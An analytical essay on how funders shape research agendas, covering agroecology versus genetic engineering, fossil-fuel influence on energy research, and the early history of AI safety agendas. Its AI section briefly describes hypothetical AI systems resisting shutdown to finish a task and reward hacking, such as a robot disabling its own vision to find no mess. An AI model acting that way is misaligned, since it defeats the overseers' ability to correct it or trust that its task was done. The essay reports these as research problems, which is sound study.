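Patents gave companies a reason to invest in genetic engineering. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a microorganism, and patents on plants followed. Monsanto and other companies then turned their research towards genetic engineering, and the private sector came to hold three-quarters of American patents in agricultural biotechnology. Companies have much less reason to invest in agroforestry, the practice of growing trees among crops or livestock. It is hard to patent, the wood takes many years to grow, and benefits such as carbon storage go largely to the public.

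Biological control, in which farmers use natural enemies against pests, belongs to agroecology, but a company can patent a method of rearing the insects used. Companies invested in it, though less than in biotechnology. This suggests they cared more about whether they could own a result than about whether it was ecological, which fits product usefulness better than sponsor interest. The evidence would be stronger if we knew whether pesticide makers, who had sales to lose, were among the investors.

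Vanloqueren and Baret argue that companies' preferences then spread to public research through partnerships. Novartis, for example, agreed to give the University of California $25 million over five years for genomics research. External reviewers found that participating administrators and scientists tended to define the public good as research that leads to commercial products.

They may have held this view before the partnership. Glenna, Welsh and colleagues (2011), in *Commercial science, scientists' values, and university biotechnology research agendas*, surveyed 912 plant and animal biotechnology scientists at 60 American research universities and concluded that scientists' values affect how much industry money they receive. If so, companies partly choose people who already agree with them.

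Other evidence suggests that commerce has changed universities less than critics fear. Brad Barham and Jeremy Foltz of the University of Wisconsin-Madison surveyed more than 1,800 American life scientists and found that most still won federal grants and published in journals. But these findings don't show which topics the scientists choose. A scientist with a federal grant may still favour genetic engineering because the government does.

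Agroecology also suffered because no company was waiting to take over its results. In biotechnology, universities did the basic research, start-ups turned it into applications and large corporations developed the products. According to a scientific adviser to a public funding body, agroecologists who had established the principles behind a method still needed money to test it on a large scale. The adviser said that research funders no longer regarded such testing as real research, while the development department thought it was too much like research.

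The private sector's share of the world's spending on food and farming research rose from 32% in 1980, in the early years of biotechnology, to 49% in 2021, according to the University of Minnesota.

Biotechnology companies also lobbied governments on patent rules and research programmes, but they could not prevent a de facto European moratorium on new genetically engineered crops between 1999 and 2004. Their environmental opponents put more effort into banning these crops than into demanding research on alternatives, which a ban would not automatically fund. Agroecology is therefore an imperfect example of undone science, because some of the groups most likely to campaign for this research did not press very hard for it.

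News coverage was just as lopsided. Between 1981 and 2008, the *New York Times* referred to "genetic engineering" 2,696 times and to "agroecology" three times. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because an article about crop rotation can cover agroecology without using the word, but it suggests that few readers knew there was an alternative to genetic engineering.

### Careers and assumptions

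A laboratory can confirm within days that a new gene has entered a plant. Researchers in China needed more than 3,000 hectares to show that mixing rice varieties controlled an important disease, because the effect depended on scale. A trial of wheat among walnut trees takes years to produce publishable results, longer than most grants last.

Genetic engineers can also divide a project into several papers, on finding a gene, inserting it and testing what it does. Agroecologists publish less, usually in less prestigious journals. Vanloqueren and Baret searched *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* from 1987 to 2006 and found 358 papers on genetic engineering, one on agroecological engineering, two on crop mixtures and two on agroforestry. Some of this gap reflects vocabulary because, as they admit, scientists seldom use the term "agroecological engineering".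 Still, a university that wants to climb the international rankings has good reason to hire molecular biologists over agroecologists.

Specialisation also puts agroecology at a disadvantage. Genetic engineers mostly collaborate with other natural scientists who share their methods, whereas agroecologists need to work with agronomists, ecologists, economists and sociologists. People who work across these disciplines find it harder to win grants, publish and get promoted. Evaluators also tend to judge success by yield, so a field with trees in it gets no credit for storing carbon or improving the soil.

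Many of the scientists Vanloqueren and Baret interviewed assumed that modern farming needed only small adjustments, and they planned for the farms they thought most probable rather than most desirable. When asked why nobody was studying variety mixtures as a defence against fungal disease, one answered that "it goes against the flow". Scientists also treated the economic obstacles to agroecology as permanent, but not European consumers' opposition to genetically engineered food. Applying this double standard to comparable obstacles is a sign of bias, and it is better evidence than any count of papers that genetic engineering did not outgrow agroecology on merit alone. However, Vanloqueren and Baret do not say how many interviewees applied it.

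### Lock-in without a plan

Economists call a technology's success path dependent when it owes much to early conditions. The more people use and develop a technology, the better and cheaper it tends to become, so a small early lead can grow. Lock-in occurs when the lead grows large enough to exclude competitors, including some that might have been better in the long run. Vanloqueren and Baret apply this idea, usually used to explain which products people adopt, to the fields scientists enter.

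In their account, the determinants reinforce one another. Patents attract companies, which look for university partners. The partners publish in prestigious journals, so universities hire more people like them. These people train students, advise governments and review grant applications. They also get results, which seem to confirm that genetic engineering was the promising field. Agroecology receives too little money to produce many results, and funders take the lack of results as a reason not to give it more.

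Research on elicitors, substances that trigger a plant's own defences, shows how this works. The basic science dates from the 1940s, but researchers only began seriously screening possible elicitors against apple diseases in the 2000s. When the screening didn't succeed quickly, many people in the apple sector concluded that elicitors were not a solution. Vanloqueren and Baret think elicitors deserved the same patience as any new approach, since genetically engineered disease-resistant apple trees were equally new.

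Changing direction is hard once a field is established. A molecular biologist who moves into agroecology gives up expertise, reputation, contacts and access to grants, and an institute that has bought expensive machines wants to use them. Old choices can have effects for more than a century. American wheat varieties launched in the early 1990s relied partly on varieties that breeders had developed or discovered as early as 1873.

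Vanloqueren and Baret conclude that the outcome was "not a deliberate and planned movement". Everyone involved behaves reasonably. Ministers want growth, companies want patents, universities want better rankings and scientists want jobs. If they are right, we should not expect to find a memo ordering anyone to neglect agroecology. Companies were also only one of several causes, so it would be wrong to call the whole outcome agenda capture.

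Lock-in still allowed some new approaches. Genetic engineering was a radical innovation in the 1970s, but it suited laboratory science, large fields of a single crop and an industry that already sold pesticides, all of which agroecology challenged.

### How funders divide the money

Several later studies have measured how much funding agroecology receives, using a scale devised by the agroecologist Stephen Gliessman. At Level 1, farmers use conventional inputs such as fertiliser more efficiently. At Level 2 they replace these inputs, for instance with biological pesticides, and at Level 3 they redesign the farm on ecological principles. Level 4 concerns the links between growers and consumers, and Level 5 concerns the food system as a whole. Research with none of these aims is at Level 0.

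*Investing in the transition to sustainable agriculture* (DeLonge, Miles and Carlisle, 2016) applied the first four levels to 824 projects that began in 2014 and were funded by the US Department of Agriculture. The projects were worth $294 million, just over a tenth of the department's budget for research, extension and economics. A project could count at several levels. Between 18% and 36% of the money went to projects with a Level 1 component, 24% to those with a Level 2 component, 15% to Level 3 and 14% to Level 4. Projects that combined farm redesign with support for social and economic sustainability received 4%, and agroforestry received less than 1%. The paper estimated that 5% to 10% went to projects with a real emphasis on agroecology.

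DeLonge worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group whose firm position on the question is clear from the press release that announced the results, *Study Finds USDA Woefully Underfunding Research Needed to Spur Better Farming Practices* (2015). But it is hard to blame corporate sponsors directly for the low figures, because the money was public.

*Money Flows* (Pavageau, Pondini and Geck, 2020), a study by the Biovision Foundation and IPES-Food, compared funders of research for African farming. Both organisations promote agroecology. The table gives the percentage of projects in each category. The Swiss and Kenyan figures cover projects that started between 2013 and 2018, and the Gates Foundation figures cover those that started between 2015 and 2018.

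| Aim of the research | Swiss public funders | Gates Foundation | Kenyan research institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional farming, or more efficient use of its inputs (Levels 0 and 1) | 13% | 69% | 72% |
| Replacing industrial inputs (Level 2) | 6% | 2% | 13% |
| Redesigning the farm (Level 3) | 51% | 3% | 13% |
| Social and political conditions only (Levels 4 and 5) | 22% | 10% | 1% |
| Symptoms of industrial farming, or neutral | 8% | 16% | 1% |

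The study's summary gives a higher figure for the Gates Foundation, with as many as 85% of its projects only supporting industrial agriculture or making it more efficient. That figure includes the 16% of projects in the last row, most of which were neutral, such as general support for research institutions. Without that 16%, the share is 69% of projects but about 88% of the money, because the neutral grants were small.

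The gap between 51% and 3% suggests that topics vary with the funder, though some of it probably comes from the method. Coders counted a project as agroecological if its stated aims met a single Level 3 criterion, and one mention of a relevant term was enough. They could read websites, strategies and scientific publications for the Swiss projects but relied mainly on a descriptive paragraph in a database for the Gates projects, where they therefore had fewer chances to find such a term. This is very unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true gap is likely to be smaller.

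The Gates Foundation doesn't sell seeds, but it favours the same kind of research as companies that do. Former staff and grant recipients told the researchers that this preference came from Bill Gates's belief in technological solutions and from a demand for quick, measurable results on a large scale. One of them said the foundation puts its money into "what gives the biggest bang for your buck".

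Comparing two public funders within Switzerland is even more useful. The Swiss National Science Foundation, which supports academic research, funded nearly all the Swiss projects that dealt only with industrial agriculture. Such projects made up almost a third of those it funded directly. The government's development agency gave much more attention to social and political change. Pavageau and colleagues suggest that publication matters most in science foundation projects, whereas the development agency wants effects on society. They also mention that many Swiss institutes depend on biotechnology and cooperate with companies. The difference between the funders therefore supports disciplinary habit as an explanation but doesn't rule out industry influence.

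Researchers also adapt to their funders. In interviews, researchers told Pavageau and colleagues that they almost always designed projects to fit funders' calls for proposals, although some quietly used the money for work the funder had not intended.

None of these studies directly compares spending on genetic engineering with spending on agroecology, so they show that agroecology often receives little, but not that genetic engineering received the money instead. More than a third of the Gates projects at Level 1, for example, concerned livestock vaccines. Companies are also not always the main funders. CoSAI, an international commission on sustainable farming, examined about $60 billion a year of spending on agricultural innovation for poorer countries. Those countries' own governments provided over 60% of it and companies about a quarter, yet only 7% of the total had tangible environmental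 aims.

### Did the better technology win?

Perhaps genetic engineering outgrew agroecology because it worked better or was easier to spread. A company can put a useful trait into a seed and sell it to farmers who change little else about how they work. An agroecologist has to adapt a system of trees and crops to the local soil and climate, and then teach people to manage it. Many of the funders and researchers interviewed for *Money Flows* doubted that agroecology could be productive or profitable on a large scale, and some said the evidence showed that it did little to raise production. A donor who wants to reduce hunger quickly could reasonably choose improved seeds for these reasons, without intending to help the seed industry.

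The rapid spread of engineered crops supports this view, but their success was narrow. Twelve years after they first went on sale, 99% of the land planted with them still grew crops with only two kinds of trait, herbicide tolerance and insect resistance. Agroecology had successes too. In East Germany between 1984 and 1990, farmers sowed barley mixtures on 350,000 hectares and cut fungicide use by 80%. However, Vanloqueren and Baret chose this example because it was a success, and East German farms were centrally planned, so it doesn't show that farmers elsewhere would have made the same choice.

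Pavageau and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of the world's farms have redesigned production around agroecological principles. If that is roughly right, agroecology has spread widely with little research money, which makes it less clear that the funding gap is holding it back.

Vanloqueren and Baret explicitly decline to judge which approach is superior. They ask whether superiority alone could explain why genetic engineering grew more than agroecology, and they make a good case that other factors contributed. They do not show that superiority played no part. Genetic engineering would also have attracted money, prestige and skilled people if it had been the better idea, so the fact that it attracted them cannot prove that the research system locked out something valuable. To show that, we would need to know what agroecology could have achieved with similar support.

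Despite this, they conclude that the lock-in justifies public intervention. They rely on outside judgements, mainly an international assessment of agricultural science that involved over 400 experts and took four years. In 2008 it called for greater support for agroecological approaches, while its experts could not agree about genetic engineering. This is the best evidence that merit alone does not explain why genetic engineering outgrew agroecology, because such a large panel rated the neglected field highly. It supports spending more on agroecology, but it does not show that farmers would be better off if genetic engineering had received less.

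## Energy and climate research: what industry money changed and what it did not

Unlike the seed companies, which were promoting a new technology, British coal companies in the 2000s were defending an old one that scientists had identified as a major cause of climate change. In 2014, Frank Geels used examples from British electricity to set out his four forms of power. He concluded that resistance from the coal, gas and nuclear industries was cancelling out the benefits of building more renewables.

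Warren (2016) summarised his argument for climate campaigners in *On renewables versus fossil fuels*. He argued that energy companies used instrumental power when they lobbied ministers. They gained institutional power by cooperating closely with ministers, who met them so often that they began to adopt the companies' point of view. Their discursive power showed in the news after the financial crisis, when coverage of energy shifted from climate change to short-term costs, which suited companies whose power stations were already running. This last example is weaker than the others because a recession makes people worry about bills whatever companies do.

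The promise of cleaner coal is an example of material power. Carbon capture and storage would trap the carbon dioxide from a power station and bury it, so that companies could keep burning coal with much less harm to the climate. Manchester Climate Monthly's *Event Report* (2013) on a seminar by Geels lists "clean coal" as part of coal's "self-defence", along with "capture ready" power stations, which companies could build at once and fit with the equipment later. The promise also gave the companies discursive power, because even before anyone had made the technology work on the necessary scale, they could argue that coal was compatible with climate targets.

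In *The politics of technology decline*, Isoaho and Markard (2020) analysed 249 articles about coal that The Guardian published between 2000 and 2017. In these articles, it was mainly environmental groups, researchers and activists who presented carbon capture as a solution until 2008. Friends of the Earth, for example, preferred clean coal to new nuclear power in 2007. The government and the coal companies took up the argument between 2008 and 2012. In 2009 Ed Miliband, the climate secretary, announced that every new coal plant must have carbon capture. The government also paid for research on the technology and held a competition to fund commercial-scale demonstration plants.

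Public research money went to carbon capture, which would have kept coal companies in business, but the companies had allies with quite different motives. The Guardian is left-leaning and gives environmentalists plenty of space, which may partly explain why the companies seemed so quiet at first. Even so, it would be hard to argue that the industry imposed this research.

The promise of carbon capture did not save coal in Britain. The technology was never widely adopted, and in 2015 the government cancelled its plans to fund demonstration plants. By then wind power was spreading quickly, and a carbon tax that began in 2013 had made coal more expensive. Coal's share of British electricity fell from 32% in 2000 to 7% in 2017, with the sharp decline coming after 2012. Geels published his account of coal's resilience as that decline was under way. The last coal power station closed in 2024.

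*Unpacking 'regime resistance' in low-carbon transitions* helps explain how both things could be true. It examines lobbying over Britain's Capacity Market, a scheme that pays power stations to be available when the country needs them. Energy companies did influence the government, but their power depended on what they wanted, which institutions they were dealing with and which ideas they used. The four forms of power describe how companies resist change, but not whether they will succeed.

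### Accommodation

Supporting carbon capture was a form of accommodation as well as resistance, since a company that did so had accepted that emissions were a problem. Ford and Newell explain such moves with concepts from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, including *trasformismo*, in which an established power absorbs its critics' demands and makes them less threatening.

Car makers have behaved similarly. *The temporal evolution of resistance strategies during low-carbon transitions*, by Geels, Smith Stegen and colleagues (December 2025), compares American, German and Japanese manufacturers since 1990. These companies now invest in electric cars while lobbying to weaken the climate rules and sales targets that promote them. They used to oppose the change itself, and now mostly oppose its speed. Japanese companies hardly resisted at first because they were developing hybrids, which still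 burn petrol, but they later fought hard against fully electric cars.

Accommodation is harder to recognise in research than obstruction because the money funds real work. *A tale of two discourses* (Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens, 2026) cites press investigations that found Exxon had put more than $700 million into research partnerships with American universities since 2010. BP has funded Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative since 2000, and critics say the programme gives little attention to phasing out fossil fuels. At Cambridge, BP funded research on carbon capture but also on battery charging, which helps drivers give up petrol. BP also sells electricity to drivers, so it could have made both grants because the research was useful for its products.

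Some universities have started to refuse money from fossil fuel companies. Cambridge temporarily stopped accepting donations from them in March 2024, after an independent report criticised its checks on donors and warned of a high risk to its reputation. Reputational risk is a reason to be careful about donors, but it isn't evidence that they had altered any research.

The fossil fuel industry's capture of academic research seems less well documented than Ceccon and colleagues say. A review of about 14,000 articles on research funding and bias found only seven that discussed fossil fuels, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*.

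### How university energy centres write about natural gas

*Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) is one of the few statistical comparisons. It covers 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. Politicians use these centres' reports, most of which do not go through journal peer review.

Natural gas suits such a comparison because its place in climate policy is disputed. It causes less local pollution than coal, and its supporters have presented it as a "transition fuel" until renewables can take over. But it consists mostly of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. A company that wanted to accommodate climate policy without giving up its main business would naturally favour gas.

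Almond and colleagues looked up each centre's main donors on websites and in reports, and separated the centres that depended heavily on fossil fuel companies from those that did not. Centres at Columbia, MIT and Stanford received particularly large donations from the industry. Many centres disclosed nothing about their funders, and information on the size and date of gifts was even scarcer. The classification is therefore rough and cannot show whether a centre's writing changed after a gift.

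The researchers measured favourability with VADER, a program that gives words positive or negative scores and combines them into a score for each sentence, from −1 to +1. They scored 1,168,194 sentences. Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding were significantly more positive when they mentioned natural gas, and much more positive about it than about wind or hydropower. They were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, a trade body that promotes it. Centres that depended less on the industry were more positive about solar and hydropower than about gas.

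The strongest criticism comes from two of Doug Almond's fellow professors at Columbia, Jason Bordoff and Geoffrey Heal. Bordoff's arguments are good, although he has an obvious interest in the outcome because he works at Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the centres that the study classed as fossil-funded.

Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, point out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence and not its attitude to gas. They tried "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas", and VADER rated it very positive, at 0.735. They also checked the 1,556 extracts mentioning natural gas that the study had taken from their centre's reports. About a third were not proper sentences at all, but page headers, footnotes and scraps of tables, and VADER had rated almost 80% of these scraps positive. When they asked ChatGPT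 for the attitude to natural gas in each of the 1,556 extracts, the results were very different:

| Attitude to natural gas | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

This makes it hard to believe that the Columbia centre writes about gas as favourably as a trade association does. It is weaker evidence against the comparison between centres, because Bordoff and Heal re-scored only their own. If VADER overstates every centre's enthusiasm equally, a real difference between them would remain. Testing this would require scoring the other centres' sentences in the same way.

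The comparison between fuels is less reliable. VADER appears to treat the word "natural" as positive, since it gave a positive score even to the statement that roughly half of buildings use natural gas for heating. If so, the name alone raises the score of natural gas relative to wind, solar and oil, whatever the writer's opinion. This might explain why even the centres with less fossil funding came out more positive about gas than about wind, a result that Bordoff and Heal accuse the study of neglecting.

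The simple idea that researchers praise whatever their sponsors sell would not explain the result for oil. *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), a shorter critique that Bordoff and Heal submitted to the journal, notes that centres with less fossil funding were more favourable to oil than the fossil-funded centres were. Most of the companies that fund these centres earn far more from oil than from gas, so the idea predicts the opposite. A defender of the study could reply that nobody presents oil as a climate solution, so a sponsor hoping to look constructive gains more from sympathetic work on gas. This is plausible, but the study was not designed to test it.

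The study also found that fossil-funded centres' reports and tweets were more positive when they named the companies that funded them. Some of this apparent favouritism may be politeness. VADER gave a score of 0.89 to an extract from a Columbia report that was mostly the title page and thanks to people who had commented on drafts, so thanks to a sponsor would presumably score well too.

Bordoff and Heal's other main objection is to the choice of centres. Their centre writes about energy markets and geopolitics, such as Russia's decision to cut gas exports to Europe. Many of the comparison centres focus on climate and sustainability, so they will discuss gas differently whoever funds them. Bordoff and Heal would have preferred a comparison with Harvard's Belfer Center, whose subjects are closer to their own.

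This is a reasonable defence against the charge of slanted writing, but it doesn't rule out agenda capture, because a sponsor might influence the choice of subjects. A centre that studies gas markets may be useful to gas companies even if every sentence it publishes is neutral. The companies may have steered the Columbia centre towards these subjects, or they may have funded it because it already studied them. The centre says in *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (2025) that contributions are general gifts, which it can spend as it chooses, and that it clearly labels the rare sponsored projects. General gifts leave researchers freer than contracts do, but they also make influence harder to trace, since no document connects a gift to a topic. A centre that wants another gift also has some reason not to annoy the donor.

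The study therefore offers weak evidence of an association between funding and tone. Almond and colleagues did not measure how much time the centres spent on each topic, and they do not claim to have shown that funding caused the difference in tone.

### What public funders paid for

Public funders have strong preferences of their own. In *The misallocation of climate research funding*, Overland and Sovacool (2020) searched a database of 4.3 million research grants worth $1.3 trillion. The grants came from 333 funders in 37 countries. Most of the funders were national research councils, and the councils with the most grants were in Japan, Canada and China. The funders also included some charities and at least one body funded by oil money, the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative, which BP financed after its 2010 oil spill there. It made only 267 of the grants.

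Overland and Sovacool estimated that from 1990 to 2018, the natural and technical sciences received about $40 billion for climate research, and the social sciences and humanities about $4.6 billion. Britain, the United States and Germany spent the most on the social science of climate change, but they still gave the natural and technical sciences six to thirteen times as much. The study identified climate research by searching titles and summaries for keywords, and averaged the results from a narrow list of nine terms and a broad list of 89.

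This differs somewhat from a preference for technical over systemic problems. Part of the $40 billion paid for research on the climate itself, including ice cores and the carbon cycle, rather than on cleaner machines. Overland and Sovacool also counted urban planning and environmental management among the natural and technical sciences, although some of that work concerns how people organise and govern themselves. The figures also cover only competitive grants. In China, France and Germany, much research money reaches institutions through their regular budgets, and it is hard to know how they spend it.

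Overland and Sovacool then tried to isolate social science about mitigation, meaning efforts to limit climate change by cutting emissions. They read a random sample of 1,500 social science grants and reported that $393 million had gone to such work, or 5.21% of all climate research funding. The share is small on either figure, but the two are inconsistent, because $393 million is only 0.9% of $44.6 billion. Counting only the roughly $30 billion in grants found with the shorter keyword list does not resolve this, since 5.21% of that is about $1.6 billion. Perhaps the $393 million is what they found in the sample and the percentage is an estimate for all the grants, but the appendices do not give the totals needed to check.

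Overland and Sovacool say that their data cannot explain why public funders spent so little on social science. One possible reason they discuss is the high cost of the laboratories and satellites used in natural science. But cost is a poor explanation for the grants they studied, because the average social science project on climate was slightly larger than the average natural science project. Cost could still be a factor in large facilities that funders pay for in other ways.

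Overland and Sovacool take seriously the explanation that social science receives less funding on merit, and they are frank about their own disciplines' failings. In one review of 4,444 energy studies, 29% had no research design or method at all. A research council could reject such work for its quality, without any pressure from an oil company. On the other hand, social scientists have developed ideas such as carbon taxes, and Britain's carbon tax helped reduce its use of coal while research on carbon capture was producing very little. Wind turbines, which engineers developed, also helped. The British case supports funding both kinds of research but provides little evidence about the right ratio between them. Overland and Sovacool want more money for social science, and they openly declare their interest as social scientists.

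Some of Overland and Sovacool's evidence points to disciplinary habit. Social scientists have done a good deal of climate research in the Arctic, although few people live there and most emissions come from elsewhere. Natural scientists have good reasons to study the Arctic, where melting ice affects sea levels, and social science funding seems to have followed them there. Overland and Sovacool also think funders assume that politicians and citizens will change their behaviour once scientists explain the causes and remedies of climate change. People trained in natural science could easily make this assumption without encouragement from industry.

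### Company money and public money compared

Research councils, with hardly any company money, spent nearly nine times as much on natural and technical science as on social science. If an Exxon research programme had done the same, critics would probably have blamed Exxon. In AI safety, as in energy and climate research, a technical emphasis in a company's research therefore cannot by itself show that the company has captured the agenda, because publicly funded research may have the same emphasis.

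Company money was also too small to have created the imbalance in climate research directly. Exxon's $700 million covers more than a decade, and not all of it went to climate research, while the grants that Overland and Sovacool counted averaged about $1.5 billion a year. But a company's gift can matter a great deal to a university centre with few other donors, so the industry could have changed what some influential centres wrote while barely affecting the field's overall balance.

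Industry may also have influenced the public funders. The British government funded carbon capture while coal companies were promoting it, and the American car makers' battery consortium let companies choose who received government grants. Overland and Sovacool's data cannot reveal this influence, because they record who paid for a project and not who persuaded the funder. But to produce the whole tilt, industry would have had to persuade research councils in 37 countries to lean the same way. Shared training and assumptions among scientists are a simpler explanation.

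Fossil fuel companies do not always favour engineering research. The Columbia centre, which specialises in systemic subjects (economics, markets and geopolitics), received about $15 million from the industry, according to student researchers whose findings Ceccon and colleagues cite. If the companies influenced the centre's work, they affected which systemic questions it studied or how favourably it wrote about gas. A count of technical and social science papers would have missed either effect.

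## AI safety agendas before the large AI companies: 2000 to 2016

If frontier AI companies gave AI safety research its technical focus, that focus should be hard to find in work from before they began funding the research. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, OpenAI was founded at the end of 2015, and Anthropic was founded in 2021. By 2014, people had worried about dangerous machines for decades, and a few had listed problems to solve.

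*Contesting AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press, goes back to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate us. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni urged colleagues to formalise the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans. An expert panel in 2008–09 doubted that AI would rapidly improve itself out of human control, but wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems might do. One of the panel's two chairs, Eric Horvitz, worked at Microsoft, so companies had some part in this work even then.

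### The early institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Its researchers used mathematics and logic to study how an AI system far more capable than people could have goals that suit people. One problem they studied was how to make a system corrigible, meaning that it would accept correction, including being switched off. A system that chooses the best actions for completing a task has a reason to resist being switched off, because the task would then go unfinished. The researchers studied this problem with toy models, and compared their work to the equations for rocket flight that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived in 1903, long before anyone could build a spacecraft.

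MIRI's 2014 research programme, subtitled "A Technical Research Agenda", did not directly address AI systems that serve several parties with different interests, as Critch and Krueger (2020) point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. No AI company had asked MIRI to leave this out.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had broader interests. Its AI research included how future systems might learn human preferences, and it also worked on policy. When FHI won a large grant in 2015, Bostrom said the money would create the world's largest group of "computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers, and policy analysts" working on the subject, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*.

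Both institutes depended on private donors, several of whom had made their money in technology. PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel was among MIRI's largest early donors. FHI belonged to the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin, a wealthy writer and consultant on computing, had paid to establish. Grants for AI safety work could be small. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) thanked FHI for $8,700 towards a project on forecasting AI progress. Together with $49,310 from another funder, this was enough to keep one part-time researcher until September 2016.

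Thiel also invested in DeepMind, but MIRI's theorems about idealised agents had no obvious use in any product, so product usefulness does not explain the earliest technical work well. Disciplinary habit explains the work of MIRI's mathematicians better than it explains the work of Bostrom, who trained in philosophy.

### The research priorities of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) used attendees' suggestions to write *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which became the basis for an open letter that attracted more than 8,000 signatures. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at FHI who had previously worked at Google, and Max Tegmark was a physicist at MIT and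 FLI's president.

| Part of the agenda | Problems |
|---|---|
| Economics (short term) | Forecasting which jobs machines will take and what happens to wages; disruption of markets such as insurance; policies for people who lose work; better measures of prosperity |
| Law, ethics and policy (short term) | Liability for self-driving cars; how machines should weigh human injury against cost; autonomous weapons; privacy; the duties of computer scientists; how to design and judge AI policies |
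| Computer science (short term) | Verification (does the system meet its specification?); validity (was it the right specification?); security against attackers; human control |
| Computer science (long term) | Verification, validity, security and control again, for AI that could surpass people at most cognitive tasks |

This agenda is much broader than MIRI's. It covers whether automation might widen inequality along lines of race, class and gender, and whether a basic income would help. But Russell and colleagues put all the economic, legal and ethical questions in the short-term half. In the other half, on AI that might transform society, every heading is technical. They do not ask who would own such a system, or what people would live on once it could do their jobs.

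They presented their lists as examples, so they may have considered these questions important too. Still, the document already emphasizes technical work for the most powerful systems, and its three authors all worked for universities. Companies had some opportunity to influence it, since the three thanked Horvitz and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis for feedback, along with economists, lawyers and many academic computer scientists.

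### How the first grants were divided

After the conference, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for research. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by a co-founder of Facebook, added $1.186 million. On 1 July, FLI named 37 winners from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. The project summaries in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* and on its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page make it possible to count the projects by main aim.

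| Main aim | Awards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changing, testing or understanding AI systems | 23 | Learning human preferences; proving software correct; making robots explain their decisions |
| Law, ethics, economics and policy | 8 | Liability for harm by autonomous systems; human control of weapons; taxation in an automated economy |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | When human-level AI might arrive; which safety projects deserve money |
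| Training students and researchers | 2 | A summer programme for gifted high school students |

Of the awards, 62% were technical and 22% were social, though a few could fit either group. For example, Michael Wellman's use of computer simulations to study whether automated traders could destabilise financial markets is counted as social because the danger lies in the market as a whole. David Parkes's work on getting many AI systems to cooperate is counted as technical, although it relied on economic theory. Moving such cases to the other group would still leave a technical majority.

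The money was probably divided more evenly. Bostrom's new policy centre, a joint venture with Cambridge, was to receive $1.5 million. That grant, together with those for a series of workshops on responsible innovation and a summit on the future of work, made up about a quarter of the total, not counting the other five social projects. However, the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described the centre's grant as funding both policy and technical research, so not all of it counts as social spending.

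The funding programme openly steered money towards technical research, so the technical majority wasn't just a result of who applied. In January, before FLI had chosen any projects, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015), which had Musk as an adviser, announced that most of the money would go to "direct AI technical research" and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. The announcement doesn't show whether Musk or FLI chose the split, and we don't know how many of the rejected proposals were about social questions.

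Musk had commercial interests in AI. Tesla was working on self-driving cars, and five months after the awards he helped found OpenAI. But little in the grants looks designed to protect those interests. For example, FLI paid Peter Asaro to study who should be liable when autonomous systems, including self-driving cars, cause harm. FLI wanted mostly technical research, but it was also willing to campaign for political remedies. That summer it published an open letter calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, according to its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

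### Five concrete problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the most influential technical agenda of the period, came out a year later. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked in the Google Brain research group, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. Christiano had one of the FLI grants, and did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor, partly at OpenAI.

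"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of an AI system. It uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems, all of which have precedents in academic work from 2015.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Academic work in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can then clean faster | Weld's grant to stop planning systems from causing harmful side effects |
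| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | A warning by Russell and colleagues that capable systems may manipulate their reward signals |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone because it cannot keep asking whose it is | Christiano's grant on supervising tasks too complex for people to judge unaided |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Thomas Dietterich's grant on acting cautiously in unfamiliar conditions |
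| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Percy Liang's grant on systems that face conditions unlike their training |

Amodei and colleagues also said that informal writings by Christiano and Steinhardt, the two university researchers in the group, had inspired parts of the paper. It would therefore be wrong to treat the five problems as Google's invention, even though half the authors worked there.

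"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had a narrow scope. Its authors wrote that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", but had chosen to discuss a different class of problem. Near the end they listed six neighbouring subjects, including fairness, misuse and the economic consequences of machine learning, and called research on them urgent and promising. They kept the scope narrow because they wanted problems that were ready for experiments and relevant to the most advanced systems of the day. They avoided superintelligence scenarios because these could lead to imprecise speculation, and they thought practical work would help against both present and future risks. They also expected accidents to matter more as AI systems became more autonomous and worked in more complicated surroundings.

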